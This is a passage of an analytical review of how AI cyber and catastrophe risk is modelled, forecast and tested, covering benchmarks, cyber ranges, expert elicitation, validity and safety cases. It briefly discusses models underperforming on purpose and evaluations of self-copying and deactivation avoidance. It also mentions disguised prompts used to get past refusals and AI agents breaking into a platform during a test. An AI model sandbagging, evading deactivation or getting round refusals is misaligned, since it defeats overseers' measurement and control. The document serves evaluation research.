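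The breakdown by factor is more useful than the totals, though it is open to the same doubts. None of the four main factors drove the increase in every scenario. AI sometimes helped mostly by making attacks succeed more often, and sometimes by increasing the number of attacks or the damage. Among the tactics, the simulated experts thought AI helped most with gaining access, running malicious code and doing the final damage, but this also varied between scenarios. Evaluators therefore can't rely on testing a single bottleneck for all cyber scenarios.

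If volunteers with an AI model complete twice as many attacks in a laboratory trial as volunteers without one, the trial has measured a change in the probability of success, but not whether more people would take up crime or whether existing criminals would attack more companies in a year.

### Counting costs instead of probabilities

According to Murray and colleagues' summary, Google DeepMind's researchers took a different approach in 2025. They drew on more than 12,000 incidents involving AI to choose representative attacks. They then had experts identify the bottlenecks, defined as stages that take at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Finally, they measured how much AI reduces the resources needed for those stages.

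Suppose an attack costs $100,000, of which $5,000 is spent on writing emails and $60,000 on studying the target's systems. An AI model that writes the emails for free saves the attacker 5%, while one that halves the cost of studying the systems saves 30%. The larger saving may make smaller companies worth attacking.

The two approaches can identify different bottlenecks. A patient group that spends three months studying its target may always succeed at that stage. The stage then doesn't reduce the group's chance of success, but it may still be the main obstacle because of the time and effort it takes. In some of their risk models, Murray and colleagues set the probability of success at the preparatory stages to 100% and count any help from AI as more attempts or as better odds at a later stage. That can give the right total, but it may hide the stage an evaluator ought to test.

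They argue for probabilities because a probability always has a clear definition, whereas a cost mixes money, time and knowledge that somebody has to convert into one unit. They also want a method that works for other risks, and they regard the two approaches as complementary. Cost seems a more natural starting point when criminals attack for profit, since it helps explain how many attacks they will attempt. It is less informative about an attacker who doesn't care what the attack costs.

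### Testing the whole chain

A benchmark puzzle covers part of an attack. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network in which an AI agent must carry out the stages of an attack in order, using what it learns at each stage to complete the next. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, has a range with 32 steps. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on welcomed the institute's ranges as closer to real conditions than most benchmarks.

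A chain of that length is a different kind of test from a single step, because small gains in reliability at each step greatly raise the chance of finishing. An agent that succeeds at each of 32 steps with 90% probability, independently, completes the whole chain about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the chain 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. On a test of any single step, the rise from 90% to 98% would look like a minor improvement.

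Real agents don't behave quite like this, because they can retry a failed step or work around it, and one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A range captures these effects, so nobody has to estimate them. It also gives direct evidence about the bottleneck, because evaluators can observe which step an agent keeps stalling at instead of asking nine experts to predict it. They can then build a cheaper test for that step alone and run it on every new model.

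Even a complete run gives only one term of the risk formula, the probability of success, and only for networks like the simulated one. It doesn't measure how many attackers there are, how often they would try, or what the victims would lose. The result also depends on the defences in the simulation. In a range where nobody watches for intruders, a clumsy agent can finish an attack that a bank's security staff would have stopped in minutes.

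A low success rate on a range shouldn't be very comforting either. If an agent completes one run in ten and a criminal can afford to try it on 20 similar companies, the chance of at least one success is 88%, assuming the attempts are independent. Evaluators should therefore report both the success rate and the cost per run.

### Stages that succeed or fail together

Jackson and colleagues' paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts to list problems with risk modelling. Several of its authors, including Murray, work at SaferAI, so the list is partly modellers' criticism of their own work. One of the main problems is that many risk models treat their parts as independent.

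Multiplying the average probability of each step can understate the risk when some targets are weaker at every step. In an invented example, half of all companies have weak security, and an attacker has an 80% chance of passing each of three stages at these companies. The other half have strong security, and the chance is 20%. The average at every stage is 50%, so an analyst who multiplies the averages gets 12.5%. But the attacker succeeds against 51% of the weak companies and almost none of the strong ones, so the true figure is 26%, about twice the analyst's estimate.

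AI creates the same kind of link between stages, since a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. The ransomware modellers partly address this by asking experts for the probability of each stage given that the one before it succeeded, and given the AI model's benchmark score. In the example, an expert who fully accounted for the link between stages would answer 50%, 68% and 76%, and multiplying these would give the correct overall probability. This is hard to do for someone who has 50 estimates to make.

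The modellers also acknowledge that their risk models don't link an attack's chance of success to the number of criminals who attempt it, though a higher chance would presumably attract more of them. Adding a link for every pair of factors would be laborious, because five factors form 10 pairs and ten factors form 45, and each link needs a number that nobody has measured. Jackson and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in those numbers could defeat the purpose of adding the links.

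If evaluators fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model underperforms on purpose, its scores will be too low on every benchmark at once, and so will every estimate that depends on them. Murray and colleagues think the probability of this would outweigh any other number in the risk model, but they haven't yet included it.

### Numbers that come from opinion

There is no data on how a Cybench score affects the number of ransomware gangs, so the link between indicator and risk is expert opinion. The ransomware study gives some idea of how good that opinion is. An expert whose estimate is far from the rest of the group's has reason to be less sure and should give a wider range, but the correlation between distance and width averaged only 0.38 and varied between experts from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently having overlooked the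 baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

Murray and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where data are scarce, and that publishing numbers lets critics identify exactly which ones they dispute. They add that experiments can't entirely replace experts, because nobody can run a realistic trial of a top state hacking unit with and without AI, or test an AI model that doesn't exist yet. These points are fair, but they are better reasons to consult experts than to trust their estimates to within a factor of ten.

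Using AI models as the experts is cheaper but circular, because the models would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves. Jackson and colleagues still see a role for them, under human oversight, because so few people understand both AI and the relevant threat.

### Indicators that run out

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% by late 2025. A benchmark is *saturated* when AI models solve all its tasks. A risk model built on it will then produce the same risk estimate for the first AI model to solve them all and for a much more capable successor. The modellers therefore choose unsaturated benchmarks, but these will eventually become saturated too. Each time the modellers replace a benchmark, they have to consult the experts again, and a single risk model can take up to a month of the experts' part-time work.

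Converting a benchmark score into a level of ability also involves rough approximation. The team ranked 47 BountyBench tasks from easiest to hardest. The best AI agent with published results had solved five of them, ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. But the risk model assumes that an AI solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. To set that level, the team added the ranks of the five solved tasks, which gives 113. They then counted up from the easiest task for as long as the ranks added up to no more than 113, which covered the first 14 tasks. The risk model therefore counted 12 tasks as solved that the agent hadn't solved, and ignored its three hardest successes.

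Some stages have no suitable indicator. The largest estimated effect of late-2025 AI was on phishing, which depends on deceiving people, but neither benchmark tests that ability. The simulated experts pointed out that AI models can already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. They may well be right, but their estimate depended little on the benchmark scores, and a better score on either would be weak evidence that phishing had become more dangerous.

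### Paths that nobody drew

A risk model assigns zero probability to any path its builders left out. The standard remedy in Bayesian networks is a "leak" term that represents all unlisted causes, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. Suppose an attack has two independent routes, each with a 5% probability of success, and the model includes only one. If a new defence cuts the modelled route to 1%, the modelled probability of a successful attack falls by four-fifths, but the true probability falls from 9.75% to 5.95%, or by about two-fifths.

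Dividing a scenario into finer steps can make the estimates less accurate. An expert who estimates the overall chance that a state's hackers get into a network will allow for methods that nobody has listed, but experts who estimate the listed methods one at a time will leave these out. The modellers therefore stop dividing the scenario when more detail would add more error than it removes.

The cyber study also leaves out whole scenarios. The method's example lists of attackers, targets and attacks produce 560 combinations, and the study modelled nine scenarios, chosen partly because such attacks were already common. Murray and colleagues concede that this favours familiar attacks over new ones, such as an AI agent acting as the attacker. They defended the choice because they expected new kinds of attack to be a small part of the total over the following 12 months. By July 2026, during a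 test, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Workshop participants suggested that, because of these gaps, many current risk models effectively give a lower bound on risk. Leaving out scenarios does lower the cyber study's total, but the study also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and that defenders don't adapt, and both assumptions raise its estimates. Nobody knows which error is larger, so a regulator can't safely treat the result as a minimum or a maximum.

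The accuracy of a risk model's absolute estimates matters less for some uses than for others. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same defence as the one that would reduce it most. They recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. If the models produce the same ranking, that may be enough to decide where to put the next test. But a regulator would need the absolute number to be right to certify that an AI model stays below a legal limit on expected harm.

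### Checking a risk model against events

Nobody can check a whole model of AI catastrophe risk, because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare it with, but parts of the model are easier to check. Murray and colleagues want to publish predictions for trials in which people attempt hacking tasks with and without AI, then check whether the results match.

They have also made a prediction about real crime. One of their ransomware models implies that once AI models can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and lock data, enough for security companies to notice. If AI models reach that point and security companies see no change, something in the risk model is wrong. A rise would be harder to interpret, because AI models, criminals' habits and companies' defences are all changing.

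## Choosing tests by how much they would change a forecast

A risk model usually has more steps than anyone can test. One way to choose between them is to ask, before running a test, what each possible result would change. *Value of information* measures this, and can mean either how far a forecaster expects a result to move their forecast or how much a decision-maker expects the result to improve a decision. A test expected to move a forecast a lot may still do nothing to improve the decision.

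### Measuring a shift in a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute works mainly with the first sense. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%. An existential catastrophe here means human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover for at least a million years. The forecaster sees a 20% chance of a finding that would lower the forecast to 6.2%. If the finding doesn't come, the forecast rises to 29.7%.

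The last number follows from the other three, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 25%. A forecaster who expects a test to lower their forecast on average should lower it now.

The simplest measure of a test's value is the average size of the change it would make to the forecast. The forecast has a 20% chance of falling by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of rising by 4.7 points, so the expected absolute change is about 7.5 points.

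The institute uses a different measure, which McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, define in an appendix. If U is the catastrophe and c is the finding, then

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

Here P(U|c) is the forecast if the finding comes, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. When a forecast of a yes-or-no event moves from p to q,

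KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how much the forecaster expects to gain under the logarithmic scoring rule by switching from p to q, if q is right. With logarithms to base 2, the fall to 6.2% is worth 0.178 bits and the rise to 29.7% is worth 0.008 bits. Weighting these values by the probability of each result gives 0.042 bits. The best possible finding would reveal whether the catastrophe will happen, which is worth 0.811 bits to a forecaster who starts at 25%. The finding in the example therefore resolves about 5% of the forecaster's uncertainty on average, a figure the institute calls the percentage of maximum value.

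The institute's measure gives more weight to large shifts in the forecast than a measure in points does. In points, the unlikely fall and the likely rise always contribute half of the expected shift each. In the institute's measure, the unlikely fall contributes 84% of the value. The institute's measure therefore favours a question with some chance of changing the forecast a lot over one that is certain to change it slightly.

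Dividing by the maximum also changes the comparison between people with different starting points. A move from 15% to 18% is 30 times as large in percentage points as a move from 0.1% to 0.2%, and about nine times as large in KL divergence. But as a share of each forecaster's initial uncertainty, the move from 0.1% to 0.2% is about six times as large. Rosenberg and colleagues think such a doubling is often the more significant change. That is reasonable for studying why people believe what they do, but an official who counts expected deaths would care more about the three-point move.

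### When a shift is worth nothing

A developer deciding whether to buy safeguards illustrates the second sense. The numbers here are invented. A new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes a loss of 100. Safeguards cost 5 and remove the loss. Without a test, an unprotected release has an expected loss of 10, so the developer buys the safeguards for 5.

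Suppose a test never raises a false alarm and catches 60% of dangerous models. It flags the model 6% of the time, and the developer then buys safeguards. The model passes the other 94% of the time, and the chance that it is dangerous drops to 4 in 94, or 4.26%. The expected loss from an unprotected release is then 4.26, less than the cost of the safeguards, so the developer doesn't buy them. The average cost across both results is 0.06 × 5 + 0.94 × 4.26, or 4.3. The test saves 0.7, so it is worth running if it costs less than that.

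If the test catches only 40% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 6 in 96, or 6.25%. The expected loss is then 6.25, which is still more than the safeguards cost, so the developer buys them whatever the result and the test saves nothing. Yet the test looks like an excellent source of information about the model, because it moves the forecast by 7.2 points on average, almost as much as the finding in the institute's example, and resolves 31% of the uncertainty.

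The same test becomes valuable if the safeguards cost 12. The developer would then release the model unprotected by default, and catching 40% of dangerous models beforehand would save 3.5. Evaluators therefore need to know what the options cost before they can judge a test's value to a decision.

One participant in Rosenberg and colleagues' study argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance. For an official who agrees, a test that could only move the forecast within that range would be no use, because the response would be the same.

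### Asking experts what would change their minds

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether experts could supply more informative questions than the ones forecasters already answer. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that probability a lot. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding whether each event had happened.

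Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of extinction risk, spent about a minute forecasting each of the 75 questions. The researchers picked a shortlist using these forecasts and rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question, and eleven concerned experts each rated a random handful. The superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold.

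Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = 0.025). For later dates the ratio was eleven, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. One popular question, about language models playing chess, scored 0.00% for informativeness. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat lopsided, because people on forecasting platforms don't choose questions for what they reveal about extinction.

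The two groups valued different things. The table gives the average share of uncertainty about extinction that an answer would resolve.

| Event | Sceptical superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response barely reduces the risk | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% | 1.26% |
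| By 2050, developers shut down a costly AI system because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2040, machines match human intelligence | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| By 2070, no AI system is both generally capable and aligned with human intentions | 0.37% | 14.71% |

On the last question, the groups would even change their forecasts in opposite directions. If no such system existed by 2070, the experts would on average become more worried, while the superforecasters would become slightly less worried, perhaps because they would take it to mean that nobody had built a generally capable system of any kind.

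With samples this small, one person can produce a high average. The superforecasters' average of 3.55% for AI systems shutting people out comes mostly from a single respondent, who gave the event a 0.5% probability but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. For that person, the event accounts for half of the extinction risk, and learning whether it happens would resolve 25% of their uncertainty. For the other seven, it would resolve about 0.5% on average. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant, and every question had at least one respondent who would learn little or nothing from it.

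To save the experts' time, McCaslin et al. had colleagues who knew the experts' views guess which questions the experts would find informative, but this worked badly. They had included one question about AI systems making purchases on their own, chosen at random from the bottom half of the rankings, and the experts placed it second among the questions due by 2030.

The ratings also depend on people knowing how they would react to future news. Forecasters often gave incoherent answers at first, assigning a higher probability to extinction *and* the event together than to extinction alone. Baseline forecasts also changed between July 2023 and a follow-up in early 2024, with one superforecaster going from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. The researchers suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions have answers, which would test whether people change their minds as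 much as they predicted.

### A test that both sides cared about

Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would settle their dispute. It brought together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Participants read background material, argued online and held moderated video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

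They did this well, but it barely changed their forecasts. The concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts credited growing government and public attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, rather than anything a sceptic had said.

The participants and researchers also came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds, and made forecasts on the most promising ones. One of the strongest was whether, by the end of 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would evaluate leading AI models for dangerous capabilities and conclude that they could work out how to copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the wild. The researchers paired every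 sceptic with every concerned participant. For 49 of the 121 pairs, one of two versions of this question would do more than any other question to narrow their disagreement by 2030.

Even so, the evaluation wouldn't narrow the disagreement much. In the pair with the median result, the sceptic's forecast was 0.2% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If evaluators found the abilities, the forecasts would rise to 0.22% and 30.5%, and the gap would widen to about 30 points. If they didn't, the forecasts would fall to 0.196% and 19.4%, and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's own estimates into a 22% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, so on average the gap would shrink by about one point. The published reduction of 5.35% uses a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Measured in percentage points, the gap shrinks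 by closer to 4.6%.

Most of the expected agreement therefore comes from the case where the evaluation doesn't find these abilities. Years without them would reassure the concerned participant a little, while the sceptic's forecast would hardly change with either result.

### Why one result moves opponents so little

Part of the explanation is that a person's possible future forecasts have to average out to their current one, so someone at 0.1% can't, without contradicting themselves, see more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%. Each side also mostly expects to see what it already predicts. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if evaluators found the abilities, but gave a 1% chance that they would find them. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance.

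The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) goes further and argues that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer, because if they had one they would already disagree less. That doesn't follow, as Rosenberg and colleagues' own hypothetical example shows. Alice puts the probability of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but they agree that extinction is very likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether it will, so waiting until 2030 would settle almost their entire dispute.

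Unlike Alice and Bob, the real participants also disagreed about what the evidence would mean. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human thinking in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They differed over whether such systems would develop goals that threaten humanity, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. A test of what models can do in 2030 has little bearing on most of these disagreements.

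Several results together might change a forecast more than any single result. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven of their superforecasters about every combination of four highly rated events, including AI-caused mass deaths and a shutdown after power-seeking. If all four happened, the group's estimate of extinction risk would rise to almost eleven times its earlier level, and if none did, it would fall to about a third of that level. The adversarial collaboration didn't ask about combinations, so its 5% doesn't measure how far apart the two sides would remain after a programme of tests.

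### What each side said would move it

The sceptics looked for evidence in real-world events. Two incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people would raise their median forecast from 0.1% to 1.3%. An AI that autonomously swung a democratic election would raise it to at least 1%. They also cared about progress in technologies capable of killing everyone, since many doubted that extinction was physically feasible by 2100.

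Theoretical advances would change the concerned participants' forecasts more than the sceptics'. A solution to the alignment problem that most careful thinkers accepted in principle would cut the concerned group's median forecast from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' median wouldn't change. A language model that provably never described violence would lower the concerned group's forecast to 8%, mainly because proving it would require a much better understanding of how such models work. A year-long declared war between major powers would raise their forecast to 40%.

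For both groups, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people they trusted would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about other superforecasters, and the concerned group's was about five named alignment researchers. Evaluators can't turn this into a test, but it is a reason to involve people both sides trust before running one.

Some popular indicators were useless to the median member of either group. These included annual US economic growth of 4% and a US law requiring tests before AI models are deployed. Learning that the law had passed wouldn't change their forecast of catastrophe, though they may still have thought the tests themselves were useful.

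### Agreeing on a test without agreeing on the risk

People who disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous can still both benefit from the same test and share its cost. In the invented example, a developer who puts the chance of danger at 10% saves an average of 0.7 by using the test that catches 60% of dangerous models, because a pass would make the safeguards unnecessary. A colleague who puts the chance at 1% would release the model without safeguards, because the expected loss is only 1. For the colleague, the test is useful as a warning. It would flag the model 0.6% of the time and save 95 whenever it did, for an average of 0.57.

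This works only if both accept that a flagged model is dangerous. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration gave several reasons to doubt that a model flagged by the self-copying evaluation would be dangerous. The model might have the three abilities only in a very weak form, or might never use them outside the test. The question did not require the model to harm anyone, and a positive finding would probably lead people to strengthen their defences.

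## When a test result supports a claim about real harm

The sceptic who doubted the self-copying evaluation didn't think that a model's success in it would make the model dangerous. A developer can make the opposite inference too quickly and treat a model that fails a test as harmless. (In a test of dangerous abilities, a pass is the worrying result, because the model has managed the task.)

Both inferences raise the question of *validity*, which is a property of the conclusion someone draws from a score, not of the score itself. For example, scores on a hacking exam can be good evidence that one model knows more about hacking than another but poor evidence that either could shut down a power station.

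### Kinds of validity

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, seems to lack it when evaluators only count correct answers. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models and found that the models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning tests than to their ranking on other bias tests. Yet developers often publish BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new commercial model.

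*Content validity* means that the tasks cover all the important parts of an ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to calculate by hand, so a language model's score wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger numbers. The two benchmarks that the ransomware risk models were based on had a similar gap because neither tested the deception that phishing depends on.

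A test has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other tests of the same thing. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an AI agent will complete, and StrongREJECT measures whether a model answers forbidden requests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how the two tests rank 19 models, with the StrongREJECT requests disguised to get past the models' refusals. After adjusting for the models' general knowledge, it found a correlation of 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The margin of error runs from 0.17 to 0.97, so the agreement could be anywhere from slight to almost perfect.

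*Discriminant validity* means that tests of different things give different results. OR-Bench, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, has discriminant validity because it ranks models much more like other tests of excessive refusal than like tests of knowledge or reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning ranked models in much the same way, so they lack discriminant validity with respect to each other.

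A test has *predictive validity* if its scores predict something that people can measure later. It is not yet known whether BountyBench's scores do, but checking Murray and colleagues' prediction about ransomware could help to find out. A result has *external validity* if it holds outside the test. Results from a simulated network where nobody watches for intruders have little external validity for a bank with a security team.

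*Reliability* means repeating a test gives about the same result. Desai and colleagues compared some of their rankings with those in HELM, a public collection of test results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, probably because HELM had shown the models worked examples of the required answer format. Only three models appeared in both sets, so these figures are rough. Reliability is also not enough, because a test can give the same misleading answer every time.

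### From "it failed the test" to "it cannot do this harm"

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Operators of nuclear plants and railways already write them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an *inability argument* for cyberattacks, which is an argument that a system is safe because it failed at the tested tasks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also sketches an inability argument, but does not claim that it would be sound, even for near-future systems.

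The argument needs four premises:

1. The tested task stands for the real step, so a model that can't do the task can't do the step either.
2. The evaluators' elicitation was sufficient.
3. There is no cheaper route to the same harm.
4. The result still holds once people are using the model.

In Goemans and colleagues' main example, the feared harm is that a technical person with no security training uses a model to attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The test is two sets of hacking puzzles, one on finding software flaws and one on exploiting them.

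For the first premise, evaluators need to know how the untrained person and the apprentice would score with only an internet search. They can test volunteers to find out, although volunteers don't have an attacker's motives or constraints. A developer under commercial pressure may choose puzzles that its model does badly on, which is a good reason to have outsiders review the choice. A model that fails both sets might still be dangerous if its skills are more useful in combination.

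How much elicitation the second premise requires depends on the attacker. A few sensible prompts may be enough if the attacker is an amateur. For a skilled group, Goemans and colleagues want evaluators to give the model tools and further training until extra effort brings little improvement. Even this may fall short of what a state could do, since it may have a secret collection of software flaws to train the model on. Goemans and colleagues suggest lowering the danger threshold to leave a margin.

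Developers don't always explain how they match attackers' efforts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework a score of 75% on this point. In that framework, the developer promises to account for the resources available to the attackers in its scenarios but doesn't specify those resources.

The third premise is the hardest to defend. Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest harmful scenarios, reasoning that a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This assumes that models and people find the same things easy, which the uneven BountyBench results make doubtful. A programmer might also build the model into an agent that achieves more than a person chatting with it would, so evaluators have to test such agents as well as people who use the model directly.

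For attacks that nobody has thought of yet, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring after release and a plan for taking the model offline. They acknowledge that the harm could come too quickly for this to work, and that a developer has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the developer has published the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't withdraw the model because other people will have copies.

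Release can undermine the fourth premise too. Users may connect the model to new tools or let it work longer than the evaluators did. The evaluators may also have had an advantage over attackers, such as being able to train the model further, but attackers can do that too once someone publishes or steals the weights.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim in the template as either true or false, and suggest that later versions attach probabilities. Suppose a developer is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and the premises are independent. The chance that all four are true is then 66%. Suppose also that the developer gave the model a 10% chance of being dangerous before the test, and that a dangerous model always fails the test if any premise is false. A failed test then lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to 3.7%. That reduction is worthwhile, but it falls far short of showing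 that the model cannot cause the harm.

### From "it passed the test" to "it is dangerous"

A passed test supports a claim about real harm only if the model used the ability that the evaluators meant to test, and the task was at least as hard as the step of a real attack that it represents. That step must also have been what was stopping attackers. Attackers must be able to get the same help from the released model despite its safeguards, and be willing and able to carry out the rest of the attack.

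The first of these can fail in ways that are hard to avoid. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, describe a task in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of code to obtain hidden text. If the flaw was in the model's training data, the model may be recalling the solution. If it wasn't, a model with internet access may look the solution up. Cutting off internet access prevents this but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers can use the internet.

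The better version depends on the scenario. Many criminals attack companies that are slow to install updates, so giving a model a known flaw and web search is a fair test of whether it would help them. A test of whether a model can discover new flaws needs software whose flaws nobody has published.

A model's failure is most reassuring when the task is easier than the real step, because a model that can't do the easy version is unlikely to manage the hard one. Passing such a task may be a poor basis for alarm, though, and if evaluators have no harder task, a pass mostly means that they need one. The strongest reason for alarm is a pass on a task as hard as the real step, so evaluators who want to be able to draw either conclusion need both kinds of task.

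### Why a test sets a lower bound

A model that completes a task in a test can do at least that much, but one that fails might have succeeded with different prompts, better tools or more time. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. Evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have found the most a model can do.

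Their main example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work in stages. Its success rate rose to 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts, so the 5% result had understated the model's limit by a factor of 20.

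Barnett and Thiergart think this matters less for misuse than for AI systems that act on their own, because an attacker can use only the abilities that people manage to elicit. Evaluators can probably elicit more than amateurs can, though perhaps not more than states.

That distinction makes the claim about upper bounds less discouraging. A regulator worried about amateur criminals needs to know what amateurs, with their skills and money, could get out of a model before the next round of tests. Evaluators can estimate this without knowing the most that the model could ever do.

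Later work supports the main point. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found that on some agent tasks, changing the elicitation made a much bigger difference than changing the model version. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that tests generally can't yet rule out a given harmful capability.

The most detailed evidence concerns how much computation evaluators allow during a test. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cyber tests, covering 12 models in total. They measured computation in *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write. Evaluators commonly allow 64,000 tokens per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but this team allowed 5 million.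 They also let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and, in half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, told the model whether each answer was right.

Larger budgets raised scores substantially in cybersecurity, advanced mathematics, expert knowledge and command-line tasks. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and did so more reliably. A small fixed budget can therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last, so an official who compares their scores may miss part of the progress.

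McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing a curve of scores against computation instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising at the end, the evaluators have measured only part of what the model can do. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the model may have reached its limit or the test may have held it back, for example by restricting the number of turns. Unlimited retries also fit some scenarios better than others. A criminal can often see at once whether a break-in has worked and try again, but a company's security team may notice the first few failed attempts.

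### What studies of benchmarks have found

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

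Without uncertainty estimates, readers can mistake noise for a real difference. If two models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, their scores on a test of 100 questions will typically differ by several points through luck alone. The review's percentages are also approximate, because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review covers conference papers, so it's weaker evidence about the private tests that developers and governments run.

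Safety benchmark scores can also be a poor guide to actual harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% test only for known types of risk, 79% rely mainly on pass or fail rates, and 68% use single exchanges instead of longer interactions. Only 36 distinguish between degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand, so they regard these counts as indicative.

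A pass rate is a fraction of the test's questions, and those questions may be much more or less common in real use. Yu and colleagues suggest a correction:

Harmful answers per query = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that are of this kind

Suppose a model gets the same benchmark score in two categories, refusing 95% of requests in each. If one category makes up 1 in 100 real queries and the other 1 in 10,000, a million queries produce 500 harmful answers in the first and 5 in the second.

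Yu and colleagues also use a benchmark score to estimate a financial cost. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the benchmark's copyright tests. They assume that 1% of queries are relevant attempts to get around its safeguards, that 0.2% of infringements lead to legal action, that a platform handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that each case costs about $31,600. Multiplying these five numbers gives roughly $14,000 a year. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark, and the other four numbers are rough. The 1% is probably too high for copyright, because it counts attempts to get around safeguards for any purpose. Still, because the assumptions are stated separately, an official can see which one to dispute.

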